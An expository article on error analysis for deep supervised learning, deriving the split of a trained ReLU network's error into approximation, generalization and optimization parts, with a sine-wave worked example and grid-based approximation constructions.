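# Approximation, generalization and optimization error in deep supervised learning, and how rigorous bounds combine them

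## What is being estimated, and what are the three errors?

Supervised learning estimates a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. In deep supervised learning, the estimate is a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, and training searches for parameter values that fit the examples. Error analysis bounds the distance between the trained network and the function being estimated. Three errors contribute to this distance. Approximation error arises because the network may be too small to represent the function, generalization error because the examples are a finite and usually noisy sample, and optimization error because the search may end before it reaches the best parameters.

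Many theorems bound the approximation and generalization errors but assume that training is perfect, as Jiao, Wu and colleagues point out in their review of the field, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026). *Overall error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (Jentzen and Welti, 2020) bounds all three errors for one training procedure, and most of the definitions below follow that paper.

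### The data and the target

An input X is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, or equivalently a point in the cube [0,1]ᵈ. An output Y is one number between 0 and 1. The pair (X, Y) follows an unknown joint probability distribution, and the training data (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) are n independent draws from it.

The same input can come with different outputs, either because someone recorded an output incorrectly or because the input does not determine the output, as a person's height does not determine their sex (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). In both cases, the best single prediction for each input under squared error is the average output for that input. This average is the target function, f(x) = E[Y | X = x].

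The theory allows a distribution of any shape, but it assumes that examples are drawn independently, which real data may not satisfy. Digits written by many different people come close to an independent sample of all handwritten digits. But in drug discovery, chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest (both examples are from von Luxburg and Schölkopf). The distribution must also stay the same between training and use.

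As a one-dimensional example, let X be uniform on [0,1] and let f(x) = 1/2 + sin(2πx)/4, a single wave between 1/4 and 3/4. Each measurement is either f(X) + 1/4 or f(X) − 1/4, with equal probability. The learner receives only the n noisy points.

No finite sample pins down an arbitrary function, since f could do anything between the sampled inputs. The theorems therefore limit how fast f can change. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant Λ if

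|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Λ‖x − y‖₁ for all x and y,

where ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates. In one dimension this means that no chord of the graph is steeper than Λ. The wave satisfies it with Λ = π/2, about 1.57.

Hölder smoothness extends the same idea to different degrees of smoothness, given by an exponent β > 0. Jiao and colleagues write β = s + r, where s is a whole number (possibly 0) and 0 < r ≤ 1. The function f has smoothness β if, for some constant B, its partial derivatives up to order s exist and stay within ±B, and each derivative of order s changes by at most B‖x − y‖₂ʳ between x and y. For β = 1 this is Lipschitz continuity again. The function √x, which rises vertically at 0, has β = 1/2 on [0,1]. A curve with a corner, such as |x − 1/2|, has smoothness at most β = 1, and β = 2 requires a Lipschitz slope. The wave meets the condition for every β,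 though B has to grow with β.

### The network

The estimate comes from a fully connected network with L layers of weights. Layer i takes in the numbers from the layer before it and returns weighted sums of them, each with an added constant called a bias. Between layers the rectifier, or ReLU, replaces every negative number by 0. A last step clips the output to the interval [0,1]. As a formula,

N_θ(x) = clip(A_L(ReLU(… A₂(ReLU(A₁(x))) …))),

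where A₁, …, A_L are the layers' affine maps, ReLU(z) = max{z, 0}, clip(z) = max{0, min{z, 1}}, and the vector θ lists all the weights and biases. A layer that turns k numbers into m numbers contributes m(k + 1) parameters; D will denote the total.

For the wave, a network with one hidden layer of ten units has L = 2 and D = 10·2 + 1·11 = 31. Before clipping, its graph is made of connected straight segments with at most ten corners, one per hidden unit.

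The largest layer size is W, and every entry of the parameter vector θ lies between −c and c. The layer sizes and c determine the network class, which is the set of functions that training can choose from.

The target takes values in [0,1], so clipping an output to that interval never moves it further from f(x). Clipping also keeps every squared prediction error at or below 1, and the statistical arguments need a bound of this kind. Jiao and colleagues likewise assume clipped outputs and bounded noise for their regression rates.

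### Why lowering the risk means approaching the target

The true risk of a function g is its expected squared prediction error, R(g) = E[(g(X) − Y)²], and R(θ) is short for R(N_θ). Nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution. The empirical risk is the average over the training samples,

Rₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [(N_θ(X₁) − Y₁)² + … + (N_θ(Xₙ) − Yₙ)²],

and this is the number that training tries to lower.

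It is not obvious that predicting Y well is the same as being close to f, because Y contains noise. For squared error the two coincide exactly:

R(g) − R(f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²].

For the proof, write g(X) − Y as (g(X) − f(X)) + (f(X) − Y) and square it:

(g(X) − Y)² = (g(X) − f(X))² + 2(g(X) − f(X))(f(X) − Y) + (f(X) − Y)².

The factor f(X) − Y has mean zero given X by the definition of f, so the middle term has expectation zero. The expectations of the other two terms are the squared L2 distance and R(f).

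This is the first proposition in Cucker and Smale's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning* (2001). Beck, Jentzen and Kuckuck also prove it in *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2020), where they call it the "bias-variance decomposition". That name is easy to confuse with the bias-variance trade-off, a different idea discussed below.

In the example, the noise floor is R(f) = (1/4)² = 1/16, the lowest true risk any function can have. A network that outputs 1/2 everywhere has true risk 3/32, of which 1/16 is noise and 1/32 is its mean squared distance from f. Any parameter change that lowers the true risk reduces the network's squared L2 distance from f by the same amount.

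This exact link is special to the squared loss. For the Deep Ritz method, which trains networks to solve differential equations by minimizing an energy, Jiao and colleagues can only bound the excess energy above and below by constant multiples of the squared distance.

The overall error of a trained network is this squared L2 distance to f, averaged over inputs. Some theorems instead use its square root or the L1 distance E|N_θ(X) − f(X)|. When all values lie in [0,1], the overall error is at most the L1 distance, which is at most the square root. For the constant network, the three are about 0.031, 0.159 and 0.177. So a smaller bound in one theorem may be weaker than a larger bound in another.

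### The three errors, one at a time

**Approximation error** is the error that would remain with unlimited data and a perfect search. It is the squared L2 distance from f to the best network in the class or, in some theorems, to one specified network. A chain of straight segments cannot match a sine wave exactly, whatever values the network's 31 parameters take. But ten segments that join equally spaced points of the wave stay within 0.013 of it everywhere, and twenty stay within about a quarter of that distance. Increasing the network's size reduces this error.

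**Generalization error** comes from using Rₙ in place of R, and here it means the largest value of |R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| over the whole class. For a single network chosen in advance, the gap is small. The empirical risk of the constant network, for example, varies around 3/32 with a standard deviation of about 0.09/√n, which is 0.009 for 100 samples and 0.0009 for 10,000. But training searches for a network with low empirical risk, so it tends to find networks whose empirical risk is lower than their true risk. A large enough network can pass through all n noisy points, which gives it an empirical risk of 0, but its true risk is still at least 1/16. The generalization error of a class containing such a network is therefore at least 1/16, however well training searches the class. For a fixed class, more samples reduce the generalization error.

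Usage varies, and Jiao and colleagues call the same quantity statistical error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a predictor "generalizes well" if its own gap is small, and they warn that this does not make it a good predictor. For example, the constant network's two risks are nearly equal, but it does not capture the wave at all.

**Optimization error** is the trained network's empirical risk minus that of the comparison network. Training has to find the 31 numbers that trace the wave. The empirical risk is in general not convex in θ, so a path that always decreases it can end at a point where it is still high.

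More search effort shrinks this error, but the kind of search that lowers the bound depends on the theorem. Jentzen and Welti draw K starting vectors at random, run gradient descent from each for up to T steps, and keep one with the lowest empirical risk among the parameter vectors they check along the way. Their bound falls as K grows but does not depend on T, because the proof uses only the chance that a random start is already good, not any improvement from gradient descent.

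A larger network reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the bounds on the generalization and optimization errors. The larger class contains more networks whose empirical risk may be a poor estimate of their true risk, and a good parameter vector θ is harder to find by random sampling when it has more entries.

### Strong bounds and bounds in probability

The overall error is random because the trained network depends on both the training samples and the random starting parameters. A theorem about the error has to account for both sources of randomness, and there are two usual ways to do this.

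A bound in probability has the form "the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ". A strong bound limits the expected error, or a higher moment of the error, averaged over both the data and the random initialization. By Markov's inequality, a strong bound always yields a bound in probability. For example, if the expected error is 0.001, the chance of an error above 0.1 is at most 1%. The converse can fail. If a procedure has an error of a million in one run out of a thousand and a tiny error in the rest, its error is tiny with probability 99.9%, but its average error is at least a thousand.

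Clipping rules that case out. Beck and colleagues first prove a bound in probability and then convert it with a short lemma: if a random error Z never exceeds b in absolute value, then for every ε > 0 and p > 0

E[|Z|ᵖ] ≤ εᵖ + bᵖ · P(|Z| > ε).

The first term covers the runs with a small error, and the second counts every other run as having the maximum error. If outputs lie in [0,1], we can set b = 1. Then, if the root of the overall error exceeds 0.1 in at most 1% of runs, its expectation is at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

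The version of Beck and colleagues' paper dated 31 January 2020 already ends with a strong bound on the root of the overall error, obtained from the lemma above. Jentzen and Welti, in a paper dated 4 March 2020, present their own result as, to the best of their knowledge, the first full error analysis in the strong sense. Their paper does add a bound written directly in terms of network size, n and K, with no free ε to tune, and a procedure that includes gradient descent. Beck and colleagues take no gradient steps; they draw K random parameter vectors and keep the best.

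### Where the split came from

The first two errors come from statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s, long before deep learning. Cucker and Smale, who say they owe much to Vladimir Vapnik and others, formalized the split. They take the function with the lowest empirical risk in a class and divide its true risk into two parts. The first is the true risk of the best function in the class, which they call the approximation error (it includes the noise floor, unlike the quantity of that name used here). The second is the excess over that risk, which they call the sample error and others call the estimation error. With the number of samples fixed, a larger class typically lowers the first part and raises the second, which is the bias-variance trade-off. Vapnik had discussed this trade-off by 1982, according to *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning* (2007).

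The two-term split assumes that the empirical risk minimizer can be found, though Cucker and Smale note that their account includes no algorithm for finding it. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added a third term for the error that remains when the empirical risk is minimized only approximately. They wanted to use computing time efficiently. The empirical risk is only a stand-in for the true risk, so minimizing it very precisely gains little, and stopping early leaves computing time for more data.

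Bottou and Bousquet define optimization error slightly differently, as the increase in true risk when an approximate minimizer replaces the exact one. That difference can be negative, because a network that fits the noise a little less well may lie closer to f. The error defined above uses the empirical risk instead, so it measures only how well the search did, and it is never negative when the comparison is with an exact minimizer. It can be negative when the comparison is with a network built by hand from the target. In the wave example, a trained network that fits the noisy points may well have a lower empirical risk than the ten segments that follow the true curve.

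## Why does the total error split into three parts?

The split comes from a short calculation that compares the trained network with another network in the class. The only fact it needs about squared error, proved above, is that a function's true risk exceeds the target's by exactly its squared L2 distance from the target. Jentzen and Welti give the calculation as Proposition 6.1 and note that it is very similar to a lemma of Beck and colleagues.

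### Deriving the inequality

Let θ̂ be the parameter vector that training returns. Let v be any other parameter vector with entries between −c and c, chosen without looking at the data. N_v is then the comparison network. Write ‖N_θ − f‖² for E[(N_θ(X) − f(X))²], where the expectation is over a new input X only. The fact about squared error applies to both networks:

‖N_θ̂ − f‖² = R(θ̂) − R(f),

‖N_v − f‖² = R(v) − R(f).

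Subtracting one equation from the other removes R(f), the noise floor, which is unknown in practice:

‖N_θ̂ − f‖² = ‖N_v − f‖² + R(θ̂) − R(v).

Training has no access to the true risks on the right, only to empirical ones. So the next step adds and subtracts Rₙ(θ̂) and Rₙ(v):

R(θ̂) − R(v) = [R(θ̂) − Rₙ(θ̂)] + [Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v)] + [Rₙ(v) − R(v)].

Everything up to here is an equality. The middle bracket is the optimization error relative to N_v. The outer brackets are gaps between true and empirical risk, one at the trained network and one at the comparison network. Neither can exceed the generalization error,

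G = the largest value of |R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)| over all θ in the class.

Putting G in place of each gap gives the result:

‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ ‖N_v − f‖² + 2G + [Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v)].

In words, the overall error is at most the approximation error, plus twice the generalization error, plus the optimization error.

The inequality holds for every training sample and every run. It assumes that the entries of θ̂ also lie between −c and c, but it does not require independent examples or a particular training algorithm. Independence and the details of the algorithm matter only later, in proving that G and the optimization error are small.

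Jentzen and Welti then loosen the inequality in two places. They replace the mean squared distance between N_v and f with the largest squared distance at any input. They also replace the optimization error with its absolute value, minimized over the parameter vectors that their procedure checks. If a run ends with an empirical risk well below that of N_v, its optimization error is negative and would lower the bound, but taking the absolute value removes this benefit.

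If the approximation error is 0.01, the generalization error 0.02 and the optimization error 0.005, the overall error is at most 0.01 + 2 · 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.055, with 0.04 of this coming from the generalization error. The root mean square error is then at most √0.055, or about 0.23, which is a weak guarantee for outputs between 0 and 1. In the wave example, the constant network that outputs 1/2 has a root mean square error of 0.177 without training.

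### Why G counts twice and covers the whole class

The factor 2 is there because the calculation switches between true and empirical risk at two networks. The gap at the comparison network is harmless, however. Since v does not depend on the data, Rₙ(v) is an average of n terms that each have mean R(v), and its expected gap is exactly zero. Averaging the equality over training samples therefore removes that gap, and a single G is enough:

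E‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ ‖N_v − f‖² + E[G] + E[Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v)].

If the three numbers above are expected values, this lowers the bound from 0.055 to 0.035. The version with 2G, however, holds sample by sample, so it also leads directly to bounds on higher moments, which Jentzen and Welti prove. A factor of 2 does not change how fast any bound shrinks as n grows.

The gap at the trained network is the difficult one, because that network was selected for its low empirical risk. Suppose a thousand networks all had the same true risk as the constant network, 3/32, and their empirical risks on 100 samples varied independently. Each empirical risk would typically be off by about 0.009, but the lowest of the thousand, which training is meant to find, would be about 0.03 below the true risk.

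Nobody knows in advance which network training will return, so G covers every network in the class. The resulting bound always holds, but it can be very loose. If the class contains a network that passes through all the noisy points of the wave, then G is at least 1/16 and 2G is at least 1/8. An empirical risk cannot be negative, so with a comparison network close to f, the optimization error is at least about −1/16. The bound on the overall error is then at least about 1/16, twice the overall error of the constant network, so the inequality is useless for such a class.

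### The inequality on one trained network

Suppose that the ten-unit network, after training on 100 noisy points of the wave, has an empirical risk of 0.0525 and a true risk of 0.0725. The noise floor is 0.0625, so the overall error is 0.0100.

For the comparison network, take the ten segments that join equally spaced points of the wave. Their mean squared distance from the wave is only about 0.00004. Their true and empirical risks are both about 0.0625, because the noise in this example always has size 1/4, and f itself therefore has an empirical risk of exactly 1/16 on any sample. To four decimals, the equality reads

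0.0100 = 0.0000 + (0.0725 − 0.0525) + (0.0525 − 0.0625) + 0.0000.

The gap at the trained network is 0.0200 and the optimization error is −0.0100. The trained network has a lower empirical risk than the segments because it has fitted some of the noise.

Suppose G is 0.0250 for this class. The inequality then gives a bound of 0.0000 + 0.0500 − 0.0100 = 0.0400, four times the actual overall error. Of the 0.0300 difference, 0.0250 comes from using G in place of the comparison network's gap, which is almost zero, and 0.0050 comes from using G in place of the trained network's gap, which is 0.0200.

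### Other versions of the split

**The exact sum.** Bottou and Bousquet avoid inequalities by measuring everything in true risk. They use two reference networks, the one with the lowest true risk in the class (parameters b) and the empirical risk minimizer (parameters m). The sum is

R(θ̂) − R(f) = [R(b) − R(f)] + [R(m) − R(b)] + [R(θ̂) − R(m)],

and they then average over training samples. The parts are the approximation, estimation and optimization errors. The equality holds because R(b) and R(m) cancel.

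The drawback is that a guarantee for an optimizer concerns empirical risk. It says that Rₙ(θ̂) is at most Rₙ(m) + ρ for some tolerance ρ, and this does not directly control R(θ̂) − R(m). To get a bound, Bottou and Bousquet go back to the empirical risks and treat estimation and optimization together:

R(θ̂) − R(b) ≤ 2G + ρ.

So the factor 2 returns. Bounding the two parts separately would give a worse bound, 4G + ρ, because each part is a difference of true risks and requires two gaps of its own. The exact sum describes a trained network's error well, but proofs usually end up with the inequality.

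*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) still uses the exact sum, naming its terms approximation, estimation and optimization risk. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses a similar sum for the empirical risk minimizer, but its "generalization error" is R(m) − R(b), which Bottou and Bousquet call estimation error. Values reported as "generalization error" in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

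**The symmetric inequality.** The review by Jiao and colleagues measures the optimization error against the empirical risk minimizer. This version follows from the inequality above in two steps. Rₙ(m) is the lowest empirical risk in the class, so putting it in place of Rₙ(v) can only raise the right-hand side. After that, v appears only in the approximation error, and it can be the best network in the class:

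‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ [R(b) − R(f)] + 2G + [Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(m)].

The review calls this version symmetric because G counts deviations in both directions, whether the empirical risk is too low or too high.

**The asymmetric inequality.** Another version in the same review starts from a different rearrangement:

R(θ̂) − R(f) = [R(θ̂) + R(f) − 2Rₙ(θ̂)] + 2[Rₙ(θ̂) − R(f)].

In the second bracket, Rₙ(θ̂) equals Rₙ(m) plus the optimization error, and Rₙ(m) is at most Rₙ(b). The expected value of Rₙ(b) is R(b), because b does not depend on the sample. The second bracket therefore contributes, on average, at most twice the approximation error plus twice the expected optimization error. Taking the largest value of the first bracket over the class gives

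E‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ 2[R(b) − R(f)] + E[S] + 2E[Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(m)],

where S is the largest value of R(θ) + R(f) − 2Rₙ(θ) over the class. Doubling two of the terms looks like a step backwards. The benefit is inside S, since

R(θ) + R(f) − 2Rₙ(θ) = 2[R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)] − [R(θ) − R(f)].

This is twice the network's gap, minus its overall error. A network far from f may have a large gap, but subtracting its overall error offsets this, so such a network is less likely to determine the maximum. For the trained network above, twice the gap is 0.0400, and subtracting the overall error leaves 0.0300. Under suitable conditions, this subtraction leads to bounds that shrink faster as n grows.

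In the earlier numerical example, the doubled approximation and optimization errors add up to 0.03, so the asymmetric version improves on 0.055 only if E[S] is below 0.025. The corresponding term in the symmetric version is 0.04. The asymmetric version also holds only on average over training samples, unlike the symmetric one.

**The version with a comparison network.** Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DRM Revisited*, analyze the Deep Ritz method and measure the optimization error against a network that they construct from the solution of the differential equation. They call this a novel decomposition with a tighter optimization error than earlier work used. The proof that it is tighter takes one line:

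Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v) = [Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(m)] + [Rₙ(m) − Rₙ(v)].

The last bracket is never positive, because m has the lowest empirical risk in the class and v belongs to that class. So the optimization error relative to N_v is at most the usual optimization error. The argument would fail if the comparison network lay outside the class.

Jentzen and Welti's 2020 proposition already allows any v in the inequality, and the signed difference Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v) appears in its proof before they take the absolute value. The 2024 paper adds an analysis in which this difference becomes small under projected gradient descent. In the Deep Ritz setting, the energy only bounds the squared distance from above and below, so the sum of the three parts is multiplied by 2/min{c₀, 1}, where c₀ > 0 is a lower bound on a coefficient in the equation.

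The new optimization error is smaller and also easier to study. Little is known about the parameters of the empirical risk minimizer, because the empirical risk is not convex in θ, whereas the constructed network has explicit coefficients and known parameter bounds. Jiao and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that this network does not have to be the best approximation in the class.

### The parts depend on the reference network

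Different versions can assign quite different errors to the same trained network. To see this in the example, suppose that the empirical risk minimizer has an empirical risk of 0.0505 and a true risk of 0.0750. It has fitted more noise than the trained network. Suppose also that the constant network's empirical risk happens to equal its true risk, 0.0938. The trained network, with overall error 0.0100, then has these splits:

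| Version | Approximation | Estimation, or 2G | Optimization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 0.0000 | 0.0125 | −0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Symmetric inequality | 0.0000 | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 0.0520 |
| Comparison with the ten segments | 0.0000 | 0.0500 | −0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Comparison with the constant network | 0.0313 | 0.0500 | −0.0413 | 0.0400 |

The optimization error ranges from −0.0413 to 0.0020, although every row uses the same network and data. The approximation error is negligible in three rows, but in the last row it is three times the overall error.

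The two comparison rows have the same total, and this is no accident. The identity ‖N_v − f‖² = R(v) − R(f) turns the right-hand side of the inequality into

Rₙ(θ̂) − R(f) + 2G + [R(v) − Rₙ(v)].

The comparison network affects the total only through its own generalization gap, which is zero on average. A worse comparison network has a larger approximation error, but the trained network then outperforms it by a larger margin, and the two changes nearly cancel.

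The decomposition includes v, even though v hardly matters, because a theorem has to bound Rₙ(θ̂) − R(f) before anyone has trained a network, and R(f) is unknown. A comparison network makes this possible in two steps. An approximation theorem shows that some network N_v is close to f, so the empirical risk of N_v should be close to the noise floor. An optimization theorem then shows that training reaches an empirical risk nearly as low as that of N_v, or lower.

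The choice of v matters once a proof bounds each part separately. Jentzen and Welti's absolute value, for example, stops the parts from cancelling. In the last row of the table, it would turn −0.0413 into 0.0413 and raise the total from 0.0400 to 0.1226. A useful comparison network then has to be close to f and have an empirical risk that training can match.

The three parts are therefore bookkeeping terms, not separate causes that can be removed one at a time. Suppose training in the example continues until it reaches the empirical risk minimizer. The optimization error in the symmetric inequality drops from 0.0020 to zero, and the bound improves from 0.0520 to 0.0500. But the overall error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0125, because the extra training fits noise. The bound does not reflect this increase because G is a property of the class and stays the same whichever network training returns.

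### How bias and variance differ from the three errors

Despite the name of the bias-variance trade-off, bias and variance are not the same as approximation and estimation error, as Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, notes in a thesis on how they behave in neural networks. Bias and variance describe what happens when the same procedure runs on many training samples. Let N̄(x) be the average prediction at x over all these runs. Then

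E‖N_θ̂ − f‖² = E[(N̄(X) − f(X))²] + E[(N_θ̂(X) − N̄(X))²].

The first term is the squared bias, often just called the bias, and the second is the variance. The equality is exact. Its reference point is the average prediction N̄, and it involves neither a best network nor an empirical risk minimizer. N̄ need not be a network in the class, because the average of two networks with ten corners each can have twenty corners.

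A simple case shows how the two splits differ. Suppose a faulty training routine ignores the data and always returns the constant network. The variance is zero and the squared bias is 1/32, but the approximation error is at most 0.00004 because the class contains the ten segments. The bias therefore comes from the training routine, not from a class that is too small.

Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that, in general, the squared bias equals the approximation error plus R(N̄) − R(b), the difference in true risk between the average prediction and the best network in the class. They call this difference the estimation bias, and it can be negative when the average lies outside the class. In one of their experiments, with regression trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six although the approximation error was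 still positive. Zero bias therefore does not imply that a class contains the target. For ordinary least squares, the bias/variance and approximation/estimation splits give the same numbers.

The difference matters for what each split implies about larger networks. Geman and colleagues argued in an influential 1992 paper that bias falls and variance rises as a network gains hidden units. Neal measured both on several datasets and found that both can fall as the network gets wider. This finding is consistent with the three-part inequality, even though bounds on G typically grow with network size. Neal observes that the growth of an older bound of this kind with the number of hidden units does not imply that large networks have a large error.

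## How well can a network of a given size represent the target?

Applying the error inequality requires a comparison network N_v that is close to the target f and has parameters between −c and c. The combined theorems use a network constructed from the values of f on a grid. This construction works for every Lipschitz continuous target in every dimension, but the required network size grows very quickly with the dimension.

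### The maximum construction

Choose Q grid points x₁, …, x_Q in the cube [0,1]ᵈ, and let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of f. The approximation is

F(x) = max over i of [f(xᵢ) − Λ‖x − xᵢ‖₁].

The comparison network appears only in the proof, so it can use the values f(xᵢ) even though they are unknown during training. In one dimension, each grid point xᵢ contributes a tent with its peak on the graph of f and sides of slope ±Λ. F is the upper outline of all the tents.

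Beck and colleagues prove that F misses f by at most 2Λ times the distance to the nearest grid point. The argument has two steps. First, no tent rises above f. The Lipschitz condition gives f(xᵢ) − f(x) ≤ Λ‖x − xᵢ‖₁, which rearranges to

f(xᵢ) − Λ‖x − xᵢ‖₁ ≤ f(x).

This holds for every i, so F(x) ≤ f(x). Second, F cannot fall far below f. Let xⱼ be the grid point nearest to x. Its tent alone gives

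F(x) ≥ f(xⱼ) − Λ‖x − xⱼ‖₁ ≥ f(x) − 2Λ‖x − xⱼ‖₁,

where the last step uses the Lipschitz condition again. Together,

0 ≤ f(x) − F(x) ≤ 2Λ‖x − xⱼ‖₁.

It remains to place the points. Cut each axis into q equal intervals and use their midpoints, which gives Q = qᵈ grid points. Each coordinate of x is then within 1/(2q) of a midpoint, so the nearest grid point is within d/(2q) in the 1-norm. The error is therefore at most

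2Λ · d/(2q) = dΛ/q = dΛ/Q^(1/d).

For the wave from the earlier sections, with Λ = π/2 and q = 10, this bound is 0.157. The largest error is 0.156, at x = 1, where the wave rises most steeply while the last tent falls. Between neighbouring grid points the error never exceeds 0.082. The ten straight segments that join points of the wave have a much smaller error, at most 0.013, because they follow the slope of the curve, whereas every tent has the same slope Λ.

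F never lies above f, so adding dΛ/(2q) to F would centre the error around zero and halve the bound. In ten dimensions, the same accuracy would then need only 1/1,024 as many grid points. The theorems below do not include this shift, which changes the constant but not the exponent 1/d.

### Computing the maximum with ReLU units

F contains absolute values, sums and a maximum, and a ReLU network can compute all of them exactly. An absolute value takes two units:

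|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

For any real z, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), because at least one of the two terms is always zero. If z₁, …, z_d are the coordinates of x − xᵢ, then ‖x − xᵢ‖₁ is the sum of ReLU(z_k) + ReLU(−z_k) over k, which takes 2d units. The first hidden layer computes these terms for all Q grid points, so it has 2dQ units. The next affine map sums the terms for each grid point, multiplies the resulting norm by −Λ and adds f(xᵢ) as a bias, which gives the heights of the Q tents at x.

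The maximum of two numbers takes three units:

max{a, b} = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms add up to b. Two units are necessary because a single ReLU would replace a negative b with zero. For a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3.

One way to extend this to Q numbers is to replace the first two by their maximum, carry the others forward unchanged, and repeat. Beck and colleagues, and later Jentzen and Welti, do this. Each hidden layer makes one comparison, so the maximum takes Q − 1 hidden layers and the whole network has L = Q + 1 layers of weights.

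Jentzen and Riekert (2020), in *Strong overall error analysis for the training of artificial neural networks*, compare the numbers in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. Each hidden layer halves the number of candidates, and if there is an odd one left over, it passes to the next round as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The maximum now takes only log₂ Q hidden layers, rounded up, and with the layer for the norms

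L = ⌈log₂ Q⌉ + 2.

They describe this way of computing a maximum as well known. Their contribution is to use it in an analysis of the overall error.

For 1,000 grid points, the tournament reduces L from 1,001 to 12. It also uses fewer units, because carrying a number through a layer takes two units and the one-at-a-time method carries a number through about half of the layers on average. That method uses 999,999 units to find the maximum of 1,000 numbers, while the tournament uses about 3,000.

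### From grid points to layer sizes

A theorem about training starts from a network of given size, so the next step is to find the finest grid that fits into it. A larger network can always imitate a smaller one, by setting surplus parameters to zero and passing the result through any extra layers. Let

A = min{2^(L−1), sizes of the hidden layers}.

Jentzen and Riekert take q as the largest whole number with 2dqᵈ ≤ A, so that the first hidden layer has room for all the norms. If A > 6ᵈ, rounding q down to a whole number costs at most a third of its value, and therefore

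dΛ/q ≤ (3/2)(2d)^(1/d) · dΛ/A^(1/d) ≤ 3dΛ/A^(1/d).

The last step holds because 2d ≤ 2ᵈ. If A ≤ 6ᵈ, no grid is needed, because a constant network that outputs the value of f at the centre of the cube has error at most dΛ/2, which satisfies the same bound.

In its simplest form, their theorem assumes Λ ≤ c, so that c limits both the parameters and the slope of the target. It also has 2^L in place of 2^(L−1). This at most doubles the minimum, and doubling the constant makes up for it. The approximation term becomes

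6dc / min{2^L, sizes of the hidden layers}^(1/d).

This number bounds the distance between N_v and f at every input, so its square bounds the approximation error, which is a squared distance. In the theorem, the overall error is an L1 distance, so the number appears there unsquared.

If c = 2, the term equals 0.1 when 12d/A^(1/d) = 0.1, where A is now min{2^L, sizes of the hidden layers}. Both 2^L and the size of every hidden layer must then be at least (120d)ᵈ. The corresponding term in Jentzen and Welti's theorem is dc³/min{L, sizes of the hidden layers}^(1/d), so reaching 0.1 requires at least (80d)ᵈ layers and at least that many units in each hidden layer.

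| d | Units per hidden layer, maxima in pairs | L, maxima in pairs | L and units per hidden layer, maxima one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 7 | 80 |
| 2 | 57,600 | 16 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 103 | 1 × 10²⁹ |

Taking maxima in pairs solves the problem of depth, since 103 layers are enough even in ten dimensions, but it does not help with width. In two dimensions, a network with 16 layers of weights and 57,600 units in each hidden layer has about 46 billion parameters. In ten dimensions, the network would be too large for any computer to store.

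Part of this comes from simplifying the bound. A direct count shows that an error of 0.1 with Λ = 2 requires q = 20d points along each axis. In two dimensions, that gives 1,600 grid points and 6,400 units in the first hidden layer, and the network has fewer than 40,000 nonzero parameters. In ten dimensions, it gives about 10²³ grid points and 2 × 10²⁴ units. The simplification accounts for a factor of 9 in two dimensions and about 3 million in ten. The rest comes from the curse of dimensionality, because a grid with q points along each axis has qᵈ points in total.

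In one dimension, straight segments make the maximum unnecessary, and Jentzen and Riekert treat this case separately. Their network computes

f(0) + c₀ReLU(x − r₀) + c₁ReLU(x − r₁) + …,

where r₀, r₁, … are equally spaced points starting at 0. The coefficient c₀ is the first slope, and each later coefficient is the change in slope at its point. For Λ = 2 and an error of 0.1, one hidden layer with 21 units is enough, although the coefficients can be as large as 2Λ = 4.

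### Sharper approximation rates

The maximum construction uses only the Lipschitz constant of f, and it uses parameters inefficiently. Jentzen and Riekert show that on the order of ε^(−2d) parameters are enough for an error of ε, so the error falls like D^(−1/(2d)), where D is the total number of parameters. The 2 in this exponent comes from counting every possible connection between neighbouring layers, although most have weight zero. If only nonzero parameters count, the rate improves to D^(−1/d).

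Other constructions do better, and Jiao and colleagues summarize three well-known results. The table shows how much larger the network would have to be to halve the error in ten dimensions if the rates held exactly, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Result | Condition on the target | Error falls like | Cost of halving the error, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum construction | Lipschitz | W^(−1/d), with L about log₂ W | 1,024 times the width |
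| Yarotsky | derivatives up to order s within ±1 | D^(−s/d) | 1,024 times the parameters for s = 1, 4 times for s = 5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Hölder smoothness β ≤ 1 | (WL)^(−2β/d) | 32 times the product WL for β = 1 |
| Barron | Fourier condition | (number of units)^(−1/2) | 4 times the units |

**Yarotsky's rate** rewards smoothness. The main tool is a deep network that computes x² very accurately. Let g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2), which on [0,1] is a single tent of height 1. Applying g to its own output k times gives a sawtooth g_k with 2^(k−1) teeth. The sum

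x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ

equals the chain of straight segments that joins 2ᵐ + 1 equally spaced points of x². Its largest error is 1/4^(m+1), so each further layer divides the error by four.

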